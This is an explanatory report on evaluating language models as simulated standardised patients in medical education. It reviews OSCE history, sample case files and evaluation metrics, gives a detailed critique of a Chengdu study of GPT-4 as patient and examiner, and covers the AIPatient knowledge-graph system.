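# Language models as standardised patients in medical training: what the evaluations measure and what they show

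## Standardised patients and the AI systems that play them

A standardised patient (SP) is a person trained to act out a clinical case the same way for every student. Medical schools use SPs to teach interviewing and examination, and licensing bodies use them in exams. SPs were introduced in the 1960s and are now a normal part of medical training in many countries. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can take over the role. The student types or speaks questions, the model replies as the patient, and in many of the studies a model also marks the interview afterwards. In this report, "SP" always refers to a human, and a language model in the same role is called an "AI patient".

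### From Patty Dugger to the OSCE

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, brought the first standardised patient into a third-year neurology course in 1963. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, the idea grew out of things he had seen as a younger doctor. One senior physician watched every student examine a patient from beginning to end, because nobody else was doing it. After a neurology board exam, a patient admitted faking a reflex on the wrong side of the body to punish a hostile examinee, which suggested that someone else could fake signs on request.

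Barrows coached Rose McWilliams, an artist's model, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. McWilliams learned to imitate the physical signs, including a blind eye, and the anxiety of the real patient on whom the case was based. Barrows also wrote a checklist on which the SP recorded what each student had done. Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson, who directed the university's research in medical education, published the method in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". Many colleagues thought it undignified. Medical schools around the country complained to the dean, and Barrows replied to each with a copy of the article.

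The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which now depends on SPs, came from Scotland. Until the 1970s, a student's clinical final usually consisted of one long case and a few short ones, with whichever patients and examiners were available that day. Gleeson (2026), one of the OSCE's designers, calls this the "luck of the draw" in his first-hand account, *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*. In an OSCE, every student goes through the same circuit of short timed stations, where examiners mark against set criteria. In June 1977, the University of Dundee put more than 100 final-year students through 20 stations in a single morning. One examiner complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom", but the format spread, although the United States dropped the clinical skills part of its licensing exam after the pandemic.

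Canada's exam for doctors who trained abroad has 12 stations of 11 minutes each, and 2,416 people sat it in 2025, according to the Medical Council of Canada's *NAC Examination Annual Technical Report 2025* (2025). The British equivalent has 16 scenarios of eight minutes each, according to the General Medical Council's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*.

### One station, from the case file to the marks

The Medical Council of Canada publishes some of its old material, including a complete station, *Sample case study Stan Mortensen*. The candidate reads in a short notice that Mr Mortensen is 51, is new to the practice, and has a blood glucose of 12 mmol/L. The candidate has 11 minutes to take a history and give advice, without a physical examination.

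The SP works from a much longer case file, which sets out the facts, history and behaviour the SP must portray. A walk-in clinic diagnosed Stan's diabetes six months ago and prescribed three months of metformin, a common diabetes tablet. The tablets ran out and he never went back. He runs a convenience store seven days a week, lives on fast food and drinks four or five large sugary coffees a day. He is frightened because an aunt with diabetes ended up on dialysis. The file also describes his clothes, which are casual and worn.

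Much of the file concerns how the SP should talk. The SP opens with a fixed line about needing to discuss diabetes medication, and from then on "must only answer the question that has been asked". A candidate who asks only about the tablets will therefore not hear about the aunt's illness. If asked about a symptom that isn't in the script, the SP says "no", "normal" or "I'm not sure". The SP must ask within the first six minutes, "Will I need dialysis or insulin some day?" If the candidate lectures Stan about the missed pills, the SP sighs and looks away.

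A second file, the Medical Council of Canada's *Sample case study Sandrine Thomas*, shows how precise this control can be. Sandrine is a chef who fears a relapse into opioid addiction. The file scripts her answer to a candidate who asks about past recreational drug use: "Which one do you want to know about?" She opens up to a kind candidate, and with a cold one she still answers everything, but more briefly and with less eye contact. It is hard to vary her manner in this way while keeping the facts the same.

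A physician examiner watches and marks the student, partly using a checklist of items that earn marks when covered. Stan's checklist includes explaining why he does not need insulin now and arranging a follow-up. It has no items for taking his history, which gets a single overall rating, while Sandrine's gives credit for asking when she last used opioids. Other schools itemise far more. *Which teaching method is more effective in a communication course* describes an eight-minute history station at Würzburg in Germany with 23 items worth up to a point each.

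The examiner also rates broader skills, such as communication, on a five-point scale. Ten of the 12 stations count, and the candidate's total is the average score on those ten, adjusted for difficulty. The Medical Council of Canada reports the total on a scale from 500 to 700, with a pass score of 577, according to its *Results*.

Some studies of AI patients use another instrument, the Mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX), a form on which a clinician rates an encounter they have observed. The rating reflects how well the student handled the whole conversation, whereas a checklist records details such as whether the student asked about allergies.

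### Why schools want a substitute

The first objection to SPs is cost, though their hourly wage is modest. In *Manikins versus simulated patients in emergency medicine training*, SPs cost €15 an hour, and a course for 36 students needed 54 hours of them, or €22.50 per student. The alternative manikins cost about €10,500 each. But a school must pay SPs again each time the course runs, and somebody has to train them and often teach alongside them. According to *Optimizing evidence-based practice implementation*, the University of Pittsburgh gives its SPs 16 hours of general training before any work on a particular case. *Student self-reported communication skills, knowledge and confidence* reports that teaching with SPs often costs twice as much as traditional teaching, because a school may pay both the SP and a clinical teacher for the same hours.

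Practice OSCEs are also scarce because they take so much money, faculty time and administration, according to *A student-initiated objective structured clinical examination as a sustainable cost-effective learning experience* (Lee, Madrazo and colleagues, 2018). In that project, fourth-year students acted as examiners while first- and second-years played the patients. OpenAI's *Practice before the stakes are real* reports that Andrew O'Malley of the University of St Andrews built an AI patient, SimPatient, for similar reasons, and also because students may meet only a narrow range of cases before a placement. OpenAI supplies the models that SimPatient runs on and has an interest in the story, but the complaint is familiar.

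### Scripted software and language models

Computer patients are older than ChatGPT. In a rule-based virtual patient, a writer composes every line beforehand, and the software matches the student's question to a stored answer or offers a menu. Such a patient cannot contradict its case, but it also cannot answer questions the writer did not foresee. The approach is still in use. McGraw Hill, the textbook publisher, sells a tool with a patient called "Mr. Perry" who complains of chest discomfort. The tool uses generative AI to help students through the conversation, but human writers wrote all the dialogue, according to Tech Brew's *A new tool lets medical students practice on AI-powered patients* (2025).

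A language model has no store of answers. The developer puts the case file into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, and the model composes each reply. It will therefore answer any question, including those the file does not cover. If a student asks the AI version of Stan what car he drives, it may well name one, although the file mentions no car. This is an invented fact, a statement that the case file does not support. Invented facts hardly matter when they concern a car, but they matter a good deal when they concern a symptom such as chest pain.

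The opposite fault is over-disclosure, which means giving information the student did not ask for. A model with the whole file in its prompt can respond to "What brings you in today?" with the missed tablets, the aunt and the coffee all at once. Developers try to make the software hold back as an SP would. The Malay-language AI patient in *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* releases information only when the student asks about it. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025) mention a system with a separate step that corrects ChatGPT's overly detailed first replies in their review of 28 studies, *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*.

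### Four things an evaluation can measure

Evaluating whether an AI patient works involves at least four questions, and researchers need a different instrument for each. The examples below all come from studies covered in Li and Lutfi's 2026 review, *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*.

To measure how well the replies match the case, evaluators check them against the case file and calculate the hallucination rate, which is the share of replies that contain an invented fact. Liu and colleagues cut this rate from 3.71% to 0.31% in a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-72B, by giving it extra training on medical dialogues. However, their test conversations had at most five rounds, and a real station involves many more questions.

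Evaluations usually use a rating scale to measure whether the patient talks like a person. Borg and colleagues had 15 students interview a social robot that spoke through a language model, and also a virtual patient without a robot body. The students rated the robot 4.5 for authenticity and the virtual patient 3.9. Some of that gap may be due to the robot's face rather than its words.

Checking the marks means comparing them with a human's. Holderried and colleagues had GPT-4 judge students' interviews and reported a kappa of 0.832. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

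An exam taken afterwards without the AI is a natural way to test whether students learn from practising with it. In a study of 145 students by Yamamoto and colleagues, those who had practised with an AI patient averaged 28.1 in an OSCE, against 27.1 for those with traditional training. The one-mark difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (P = .01).

A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the others. Suppose an AI Stan recites his whole file in reply to the first question. His hallucination rate is zero because he has invented nothing, but he sounds nothing like a tired shopkeeper. An automated marker and a human examiner could agree perfectly that the history is complete, and both would be crediting the student for questions the student never asked. Another Stan might be entirely believable but make up an allergy.

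Learning can also depend on things other than the quality of the patient. Brügge and colleagues had 21 students practise on AI patients but gave only some of them feedback. The feedback group scored higher on a scale of clinical reasoning, 3.60 against 3.02. Both groups had the same sort of AI patient, so the comparison measures the effect of the feedback and can't show how good the patient was.

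Researchers most often ask whether students liked the system. Zeng and colleagues found that evaluations concentrated on user experience. Of the 23 studies that tested a system in use, five measured learning objectively and three used a validated instrument.

### What the January 2026 review found

Li and Lutfi searched nine databases for studies published between January 2020 and 18 August 2025, and included 39. A typical study had 10 to 50 students and three to ten expert judges. Only 12 of the 39 had a control group or compared the AI patient with anything else. Seven reported no formal evaluation.

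Li and Lutfi did not pool the results because the studies used different metrics on different scales, many left out the standard deviations or confidence intervals that pooling needs, and sample sizes varied widely. The results can therefore only be given as ranges, not as an average effect. For example, hallucination rates ran from 0.31% to 5%, and coverage of the relevant information from about 34% to 94%.

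The review's headline range for diagnostic accuracy (0.45 to 0.98) includes scores from studies of AMIE, a Google system that plays the doctor. How often a model names the right disease has little to do with how well it plays a patient with that disease. Two of the AMIE entries also list the same 20 physicians and the same result, and two entries for Borg's robot list the same 15 students and nearly identical ratings, so the review probably covers slightly fewer than 39 separate experiments.

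Li and Lutfi propose minimum standards for future systems, including a hallucination rate of no more than 5% and a kappa of at least 0.80. These targets are sensible, but they are based on existing systems' scores, not on evidence about how much error is acceptable in training or exams.

### Practice and pass-fail decisions

That tolerance depends on the use. Formative assessment guides learning by letting the student try, get comments and try again. Summative assessment decides whether the student passes. The same station can serve either purpose, but SP trainers prepare differently for each. Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, describe a continuum from high-stakes exams, where the SP's behaviour has to be highly repeatable so that each candidate gets a fair and equal chance, to teaching, where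 the SP can be more flexible and respond to what the learner needs.

An invented allergy in a practice session wastes a few minutes, and a teacher can clear it up. In an exam, it gives one candidate a different test from everyone else, which could matter near the pass mark (a score of 576 in the Canadian exam is a fail). Exam bodies set pass marks carefully. In Britain, examiners give each performance marks and an overall judgement of unsatisfactory, borderline, satisfactory or good. A method called borderline regression fits a line through the marks and judgements to find the mark that corresponds to "borderline" at each station. The regulator adds these station scores together, then adds one standard error of measurement to allow for the exam's imprecision, according to the General Medical Council's *Understanding your results*.

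OSCEs are imprecise even without AI patients. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* gives a reliability of roughly 0.56 for exams with fewer than ten stations and 0.74 for longer ones, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. An AI patient therefore doesn't have to be flawless to be usable in an exam, but any inconsistency it introduces adds to the existing error.

A school needs fairly modest evidence to use an AI patient for practice. A controlled comparison should show that students who used it do better than students who spent the time another way, and there should be some assurance that it does not teach bad habits. A pass-fail exam requires much more evidence. Every candidate must meet the same patient, and the marks must be right near the pass line as well as on average. Studies of automated scoring usually find close average agreement between a model and an examiner, but this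 does not establish that marks near the pass line are right. Current practice is mostly cautious. At St. Edward's University in Texas, Carlos Castañeda has trainee counsellors practise on a simulated client that also scores them. OpenAI describes the score as advisory, and Castañeda reads the transcript and sets the grade.

### The age of the models

Almost all the published results come from models that are now old. Zeng and colleagues examined 23 studies of models in use. Twelve used some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in 2022, and two used the older GPT-3. The newest model was GPT-4o, from 2024. All but one of the studies used OpenAI's models.

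The Li and Lutfi review also includes a study by Haider and colleagues that compared GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o with two rival models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. The study found no significant differences between the models, but it had no human participants, as one AI interviewed another.

Both reviews had stopped collecting studies by August 2025, so neither includes tests of the strongest models available in late 2026. Research has continued since then, including the Malay-language study from September 2026. Current models probably invent facts less often than the older rates suggest, because they should be better at keeping to a case file. It is harder to tell whether the findings on manner still apply, because a more capable model does not necessarily wait to be asked before giving information.

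## The West China Hospital test of ChatGPT as patient and examiner

One early study shows how an AI patient that gives away too much can also distort the student's marks. In *Application of Large Language Models in Medical Training Evaluation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT play the patient and then mark the interview in the same conversation. The team works mainly at West China Hospital of Sichuan University in Chengdu, whose simulation centre supplied the SP script and the marking criteria. They used GPT-4 and collected data in November and December 2023 and in August 2024. They concluded that ChatGPT is "a viable tool for simulating standardized patients in medical assessments".

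### A mark of 75 for irrelevant questions

In the first phase, the researchers gave ChatGPT only the name of a disease. They chose inflammatory bowel disease, a long-term inflammation of the gut that is easy to confuse with other illnesses. ChatGPT had to act as an SP and then assess the person interviewing it, without a case file or marking criteria. It made up a medical record, and the researchers report that it kept to this record for the rest of the conversation.

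The researchers played the student at three levels of skill. In the poor interviews they asked nothing relevant to the disease and spoke too casually. The medium interviews mixed relevant and irrelevant questions, and the good ones were precise and stayed on the subject. They ran three tests at each level and had ChatGPT give ten marks in each. The poor interviews averaged 74.7 out of 100, the medium ones 82.7 and the good ones 85.0.

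ChatGPT ranked the poor, medium and good interviews in the right order, although the difference between medium and good could be due to chance (P = .16). A poor interview consisted of four questions, all basically irrelevant, yet it earned three-quarters of the marks, only about ten points fewer than a good one. A student practising with this system could ask nothing relevant and still think the interview had gone fairly well. In an exam with a pass mark of 60 or 70, the same student would usually pass.

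Without criteria, ChatGPT invented its own, which varied slightly between trials but always amounted to relevance, medical history, clinical reasoning, professionalism and problem-solving. Wang and colleagues attribute the high marks to ChatGPT being trained to avoid offending people, which could make it less likely to give a low mark that it can't justify in detail. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their later figures show that the problem became smaller but remained after they supplied detailed criteria, although they write that it disappeared.

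The 30 marks at each level in this phase came from three tests, each of which ChatGPT marked ten times. The comparison between poor and medium interviews (P < .001) therefore shows that ChatGPT consistently marks these particular interviews differently, but not how it would mark 30 different students.

### Five conversations with known marks

For the second phase, the researchers used an SP script containing a patient's medical record, a set of marking criteria and a sample conversation that earns full marks. They added and deleted questions to produce five versions of the conversation, whose correct marks were 7, 21, 26, 30 and 32. The paper also gives these marks as 20, 60, 75, 85 and 90 out of 100, which implies a maximum of about 35.

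The researchers put each version's questions to ChatGPT, checked the answers against the medical record, and had ChatGPT mark each interview 30 times. They then rewrote the prompt and repeated the process with the same questions, for 300 marks in all.

The best feature of this design is that the correct marks are known. Human examiners disagree with each other, so when a model and an examiner give different marks, either could be wrong. Here the list of questions determines the correct mark, so any difference is ChatGPT's error. But this only works for items that can be checked from a transcript, such as whether the student asked about past medicines.

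The simulation centre's own scoring sheet covers much more than which questions the student asks. It rates how well the student organises the conversation, chooses between open and closed questions, checks the information and avoids jargon. Under "humanistic care", it rates the student's tone of voice and how much the student comforts the patient. The researchers left subjective judgements out of the marking because they thought ChatGPT was unsuited to them. A student who asked every question on the list in a cold voice would therefore lose no marks.

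The short original prompt contained the medical record and instructions for ChatGPT to play a standardised patient for a first-year medical student, answer based on the facts, and finally rate the consultation against the criteria. With this prompt, the average mark ChatGPT gave was too high for all five conversations.

### The six added instructions

The researchers read through the conversations, collected the faults, and wrote a new instruction for each one.

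Some of ChatGPT's answers were too technical. When the researchers asked where it felt unwell, it replied "Processus xiphoideus", the Latin name for the small tip at the bottom of the breastbone. A real patient would say that their chest hurt. After the new prompt told ChatGPT to behave like an ordinary person without much medical knowledge and to avoid jargon, it described its discomfort in everyday words.

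ChatGPT also expressed anxiety in only one of the five original conversations, when it mentioned a fear that the illness had gone on too long. SPs often have to ask an anxious question, as Stan Mortensen does about dialysis. The researchers told ChatGPT to wait until the student summarised the symptoms, confirm or correct the summary, and then ask something like "Can my illness be cured?" It did so, but they concede its tone may seem "mechanical". The instruction is much cruder than Stan's file, which gives him a reason for his fear as well as a question.

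The third fault was over-disclosure. When the researchers asked about vomiting, ChatGPT said that it had brought up undigested food, then added that its stools were normal and not black. The medical record described the stools straight after the vomiting, so ChatGPT had apparently continued to the next item. The researchers told it to answer only the question, and its replies became short and plain. They describe this as going "from one extreme to another", but they preferred the shorter replies.

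Over-disclosure is still a problem with newer models. According to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), oversharing and a lack of variety in behaviour are the most common problems in simulating patients with language models. The psychiatric simulator in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) has a more elaborate disclosure rule than the one from Chengdu. The rule is meant to make disclosure depend on the question, the sensitivity of the subject and the patient's point of view.

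ChatGPT occasionally contradicted the record, once placing the discomfort in its head when the record listed the stomach. Wang and colleagues write in one place that such errors came up several times, and in another that this error happened only once, apart from a conversation in which ChatGPT apparently made up part of the history. The new prompt included the instructions to follow the record strictly and "do not compile information". "Compile" presumably means "make up" here, so a school that copies the prompt should correct the wording.

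ChatGPT also had trouble answering "No". When the researchers asked whether it had ever had a heart attack, it apologised and said it could not confirm this because the medical record did not mention it, which a real patient would not say. Once they changed the prompt to state that the patient had no diseases or symptoms beyond those in the record, ChatGPT began to answer "No". The Canadian case files have a similar rule for SPs, but they also allow "I'm not sure". The Chengdu rule works only if the record is complete. If the case writer forgets to mention a cough that belongs to the illness, the AI patient will deny having one, and the student may wrongly rule it out.

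The last instruction dealt with marking. ChatGPT sometimes treated the list of criteria as a record of the conversation and gave marks for questions the student had never asked. The researchers told it to check the conversation for each item and give zero if the question was missing.

### How a talkative patient raises the marks

The researchers describe one case in which over-disclosure led directly to a wrong mark. They asked ChatGPT whether it had had other stomach diseases. It answered fully, saying which ones and when, but then added that it had first gone to hospital about the present illness two months earlier. When it marked the interview, it gave full marks for asking about previous hospital visits, although nobody had asked. The researchers queried this, and ChatGPT replied that the item should count because the conversation mentioned the visit.

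The same model supplied the information as the patient and gave the student marks for it as the examiner. This kind of error can only raise marks, and it helps weak students most. A student who has covered a fifth of the list leaves far more unasked questions for the patient to answer by accident than one who has covered nearly all of it.

Stricter marking alone would not solve the problem. If the patient has already mentioned the hospital visit, a sensible student has no reason to ask about it, and a strict examiner will then give that student zero for the item. The patient also has to hold the information back until asked. In the Chengdu prompt, the instruction to answer only the question and the instruction to check whether the student asked each question therefore depend on each other. The researchers added all six instructions at once, so the study can't show how much of the improvement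 came from any one of them.

Later developers have tried to control the marking with ordinary software. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Based System for Medical History-Taking* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese training system in which the model has to quote the part of the conversation that earns each mark. A program then checks that the quotation occurs in the transcript and contains certain required words. This rules out marks for things nobody said. It would catch the hospital-visit error only if the quotation had to come from the student, because the patient did mention the visit.

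### Working out the score difference percentage

Wang and colleagues measured the marking with the score difference percentage (SDP). For a single mark, this is the size of the error as a percentage of the correct mark:

SDP = |mark given − correct mark| ÷ correct mark × 100%

The vertical bars mean that an error of two points counts the same whether the mark is too high or too low. The SDP for a conversation is the average over its 30 marks. With the original prompt, ChatGPT gave the weakest conversation an average of 12.633 when the correct mark was 7. The error is 5.633, which is 80.5% of 7.

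| Correct mark | Original prompt: average mark | Original prompt: SDP | Revised prompt: average mark | Revised prompt: SDP | P value, revised marks against correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.6 | 80.5% | 7.0 | 11.0% | .28 |
| 21 | 26.6 | 28.7% | 20.3 | 5.4% | <.001 |
| 26 | 32.0 | 24.1% | 24.0 | 7.6% | <.001 |
| 30 | 32.1 | 7.1% | 29.8 | 3.6% | .81 |
| 32 | 34.8 | 8.8% | 32.8 | 2.8% | <.001 |

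The revised prompt brought the average mark for the weakest conversation down to 7.033, almost exactly the correct mark of 7, but the SDP was still 10.95% because ChatGPT made errors in both directions. An SDP of 10.95% on a correct mark of 7 is an average error of about 0.77 marks, or 23 marks over the 30 attempts. The 30 marks together were only one mark too high, so ChatGPT must have given a total of 12 marks too many in some attempts and 11 too few in others. These errors nearly cancel out in the average, but the SDP counts them all. The SDP is the fairer measure because a student receives one mark, not the average of 30.

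The overall SDP fell from 29.83% to 6.06%, a 4.9-fold improvement. In one place the paper says 20 times, which its figures do not support. Each overall figure is the plain average of the five conversations, and more than half of the original 29.83% comes from the weakest one. ChatGPT gave the 7-mark and 21-mark conversations about the same number of extra marks, between five and six on average, which is a much larger proportion of 7 than of 21. In marks, the typical error fell from about 4.6 to about 1.2, out of roughly 35.

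With the original prompt, ChatGPT's marks also varied widely between attempts. The published standard deviation for the weakest conversation works out at about seven marks, as large as the correct mark. ChatGPT gave the conversation whose correct mark was 32 an average of 34.8, so it must have awarded full marks almost every time. Errors were smaller for the good conversations partly because there was little room to overmark them.

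These figures also contradict the claim that detailed criteria stopped ChatGPT from scoring too high. The original prompt in this phase included the criteria, and ChatGPT still gave about 36% to a conversation worth 20%. That is far better than 74.7 for irrelevant questions, but it would mislead a student. The revised prompt removed the overscoring of the weakest conversation, at least on average. The problem may recur, since *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, still gave weaker students relatively high marks compared with their teachers' marks.

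### The errors that remained

Under the revised prompt, the marks still differed significantly from the correct mark in three of the five conversations (P < .001), though a significant difference was not necessarily a large one. The marks for the 32-mark conversation differed significantly despite having the smallest SDP in the table. Those for the 7-mark conversation had the largest SDP under the revised prompt but did not differ significantly, because the test detects errors that lean consistently one way and these were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct mark.

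The revised prompt also changed the direction of ChatGPT's error on the 26-mark conversation, from an average of six marks too many to two too few. The published figures imply that none of the 30 scores with the revised prompt was too high. The strict instruction to give zero for missing questions probably made ChatGPT overlook some questions that the student had asked. With the revised prompt, ChatGPT still gave the 32-mark conversation nearly one mark too many.

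Small errors like these could decide whether someone passes. Over its 30 attempts under the revised prompt, ChatGPT gave 27 marks too few and only seven too many. If the pass mark were 60%, the score the 21-mark conversation deserved, a student who should just have passed would often have failed. A second examiner, or human review of every borderline case, would catch many of these errors.

The SDP can also miss errors because it uses only the total mark. If ChatGPT credits a question that the student never asked and overlooks one that the student did ask, the total is right and the SDP is zero, but the feedback, which is the purpose of practice sessions, is wrong about both questions. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues compared their system with teachers item by item. Wang and colleagues report no item-by-item results.

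### The second script

The researchers had written the new instructions after studying the faults in these same conversations, so the improvement could have been specific to those conversations. They also ran a fairer test, using the revised prompt with a script that had played no part in the revision. They tested all four combinations of English and Chinese for the prompt and the dialogue, with 15 marks for each combination and 60 in all.

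The best result, an SDP of 3.21%, came from an English prompt with a Chinese dialogue. The SDP was 3.46% when both were in English or both in Chinese, and 4.2% with a Chinese prompt and an English dialogue. None of these differences was significant. With only 15 marks per combination, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, but all four figures are low. The paper's abstract gives 3.21% as the average for the new script, although it is the figure for the best combination.

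This part of the study seems to have been added late. The abstract of the first version, submitted in April 2024, mentions neither a second script nor any data from August. According to the dates published with the article, the journal sent the reviewers' comments on 9 August 2024, and Wang and colleagues returned a revised paper on 24 August.

It is encouraging that the prompt worked on another case, but the result is weaker than it looks. The SDP depends heavily on the correct mark, which the paper doesn't give for the new conversation. On the first script, the revised prompt had an SDP of between 2.8% and 3.6% on the two best conversations and 11% on the worst, so 3% to 4% is about what one would expect if the new conversation was a good one. The researchers also didn't try the original prompt on the new script, so we can't tell how much the six instructions helped there.

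### Is ChatGPT a viable patient?

The SDP measures ChatGPT's performance as an examiner, not as a patient. It would be the same if a human SP had answered the questions perfectly and ChatGPT had only marked the transcript. The abstract says that the revised prompt "significantly improved ChatGPT's realism, clinical accuracy, and adaptability", but the researchers ran statistical tests only on the marks.

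The researchers judged the simulated patient by reading the conversations themselves. They noted the faults, changed the prompt, and settled on the final version when the patient's behaviour satisfied them. This is a reasonable way to develop a prompt, and their examples are convincing. But nobody outside the team rated how realistic the patient was, and the team did not count how many answers were wrong or gave too much away, before or after the revision. A reader therefore can't tell whether over-disclosure, the fault most likely to distort the marks, became rare or just less frequent.

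No students took part in the Chengdu study. The researchers asked questions from a prepared list, in a form they already knew from the script would work. Students ask vague questions, repeat themselves and misspell words, and their interviews can be long. The 31 students who used Liu and colleagues' system asked between 77 and 110 questions per case on average. Instructions given at the start of a conversation may have less effect by the eightieth question, but the Chengdu study did not test this.

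The experiments included no SPs, so they don't show whether ChatGPT is better or worse than a trained human at keeping to the case or withholding information. The paper calls ChatGPT a cost-effective alternative to SPs but reports no costs for either.

The limitations section mentions none of this. It lists the language of the conversations and the restriction to objective criteria, then says that the revised prompt "represents the optimal approach" while calling for further research. That is a strong claim for a prompt the researchers compared with only one other. The first version of the paper had the question "Can ChatGPT Be a Standardized Patient?" in its title, and its abstract ended with a warning that ChatGPT needed further refinement before it would be reliable in clinical assessment. The published abstract omits the warning, although a similar one remains at the end of the article.

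The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, with strict instructions, the 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-4 could mark a checklist to within about one mark in 35 on average when researchers asked the questions. That makes GPT-4 a promising examiner for practice sessions, provided the simulated patient doesn't give the answers away.

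## Whether an AI patient's answers match the case

Wang and colleagues fixed the wrong answers they noticed in Chengdu but did not count them. Among teams that did count errors, the rate ranges from four in 547 answers (0.7%) to about one in 17 (6%). The teams used different models and cases, but much of the variation comes from how each team defined an error.

### Contradicting, omitting and inventing

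Some answers contradict the case file. *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5. It played Ferdinand Wunderlich, a patient whose weight loss and thirst point to diabetes. According to the file, he drinks four to five litres of water a day, which is 28 to 35 litres a week. When a student asked how much he drank in a week, the chatbot answered 10 to 12 litres. That is roughly what a healthy person drinks, so the mistake hid one of the main clues to the diagnosis.

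Other answers leave out a fact that the case contains. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played patients about to have surgery. When testers asked about ketone levels, an electrocardiogram, height and weight, and injuries elsewhere on the body, the model said the information was not available, although the case included all of it. An AI patient that refuses to discuss a sensitive subject makes the same kind of error.

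An AI patient that invents a fact missing from the case file isn't always at fault, because SPs sometimes have to do the same. *Actor feedback and rigorous monitoring* describes how researchers prepared an actor to play the daughter of a dying man in meetings with intensive care doctors. They listed 20 questions and statements that the doctors were likely to use, drafted a reply to each, and added background about the father's life and health. A doctor could still ask something this material didn't cover, and the actor would have to improvise an answer to keep the scene going.

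Strictly speaking, a patient who answers "no" about a symptom outside the script, as the Canadian case files prescribe, adds a fact to the case. Three experts who rated AI patients for *DIPSY* (2026), an evaluation of psychiatric interviewing, disagreed about such denials. One counted them as violations and gave an average of about 3.9 out of 5 for keeping to the profile. The other two did not, and their averages were above 4.7. *DIPSY* defends the denials on the grounds that each profile contains everything needed to diagnose the intended disorder, so denying other symptoms can rule out wrong diagnoses but never the right one. Like the similar rule in the Chengdu prompt, this works only if the profile is complete.

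Details that an AI patient invents do more harm when they change from one student to the next. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), an AI patient described past psychotherapy in one interview and denied it in two others. The profile didn't mention psychotherapy, so none of the three answers contradicted it, but the interviewers heard different histories. Another patient contradicted its profile, which listed no alcohol, by saying it occasionally drank wine. None of the clinicians reported a factual inconsistency.

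### One question through three designs

A case might record chest soreness for the past six to eight months, and a student might ask, "How long have you experienced soreness in your chest?"

In the simplest design, the prompt contains the whole case file, the model has to find the right line itself, and nothing checks the reply. Holderried and colleagues found that their chatbot used the facts more reliably when the prompt described in plain words what each list contained. If the file doesn't say how long a symptom has lasted, the model will probably make up a duration, and it could make up a different one if the student asks again later.

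A running record of the conversation deals with that second problem. A language model doesn't retain earlier questions by itself, so the software has to send them again each time. The Wunderlich chatbot received the complete chat history with every new question. Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback*, also record the position of the patient's body. If the student lifts the virtual patient's arm, the new position goes into the next prompt, and the patient can react with pain if the case calls for it. The record helps keep the patient's answers consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the case. If the patient wrongly says "two weeks" early on, the record includes that mistake, and the model will tend to repeat it.

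The third design looks the answer up. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, built a system called AIPatient, which stores each patient's facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked items. The patient links to "soreness in chest", which links to "6–8 months". Six agents, meaning separate uses of a language model with separate instructions, deal with the student's question:

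1. The Abstraction Agent reduces the question to its general form, the duration of a symptom.
2. The Query Generation Agent writes a database query for it.
3. The Retrieval Agent returns the linked facts.
4. The Checker Agent tests whether these facts answer the question. If they don't, it has the question rephrased and the search repeated.
5. The Rewrite Agent turns the result into a first-person reply that suits the patient's personality.
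6. The Summarization Agent updates the record of the conversation.

The Rewrite Agent never sees the whole graph, so it can reveal less than a model with the entire case file in its prompt. But if a search fails, the simulated patient may lack information about its own illness.

### How accurate AIPatient is

AIPatient bases its simulated patients on 1,500 hospital records from MIMIC-III, a database of real intensive care records with identifying details removed. GPT-4 Turbo extracted the facts from the discharge summaries. On 100 records that doctors had labelled, its F1 score was 0.89, where 1 would mean that it found every fact and added no false ones. Agreement between two doctors labelling the same records was only 0.79, so some of the model's apparent errors may be matters of judgement.

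To test the AI patient's answers, two researchers read the discharge summaries of 56 patients and wrote 524 questions with known answers. The team put these questions to different versions of the system.

| Version | All questions | Symptoms | Medical history | Family and social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, no agents | 68.94% | 64.29% | 53.45% | 13.33% |
| Graph and Query Generation Agent only | 82.62% | 88.80% | 25.81% | 60.00% |
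| The same, with worked examples in the prompt | 92.94% | 90.48% | 69.35% | 82.22% |
| Full system | 94.15% | 91.20% | 87.10% | 85.56% |

Judging by the reported percentages, the plain model seems to have got 12 of 90 questions on family and social history right, and the full system 77. But most of the overall improvement came from the graph and a few worked examples in the prompt. Adding the Retrieval and Abstraction Agents raised overall accuracy by only about one point, although it helped a lot with medical history. That was the category in which the graph alone did worse than no graph, perhaps because a database query has to match the record's wording for a past illness.

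Easy questions raise the overall figure of 94.15% and make the system look a little better than it is. Every version that used the graph answered questions about admission details, allergies and vital signs almost perfectly, but even the full system got about one in seven questions on family and social history wrong. In a case like Stan Mortensen's, those questions bring out the fast food and the aunt on dialysis.

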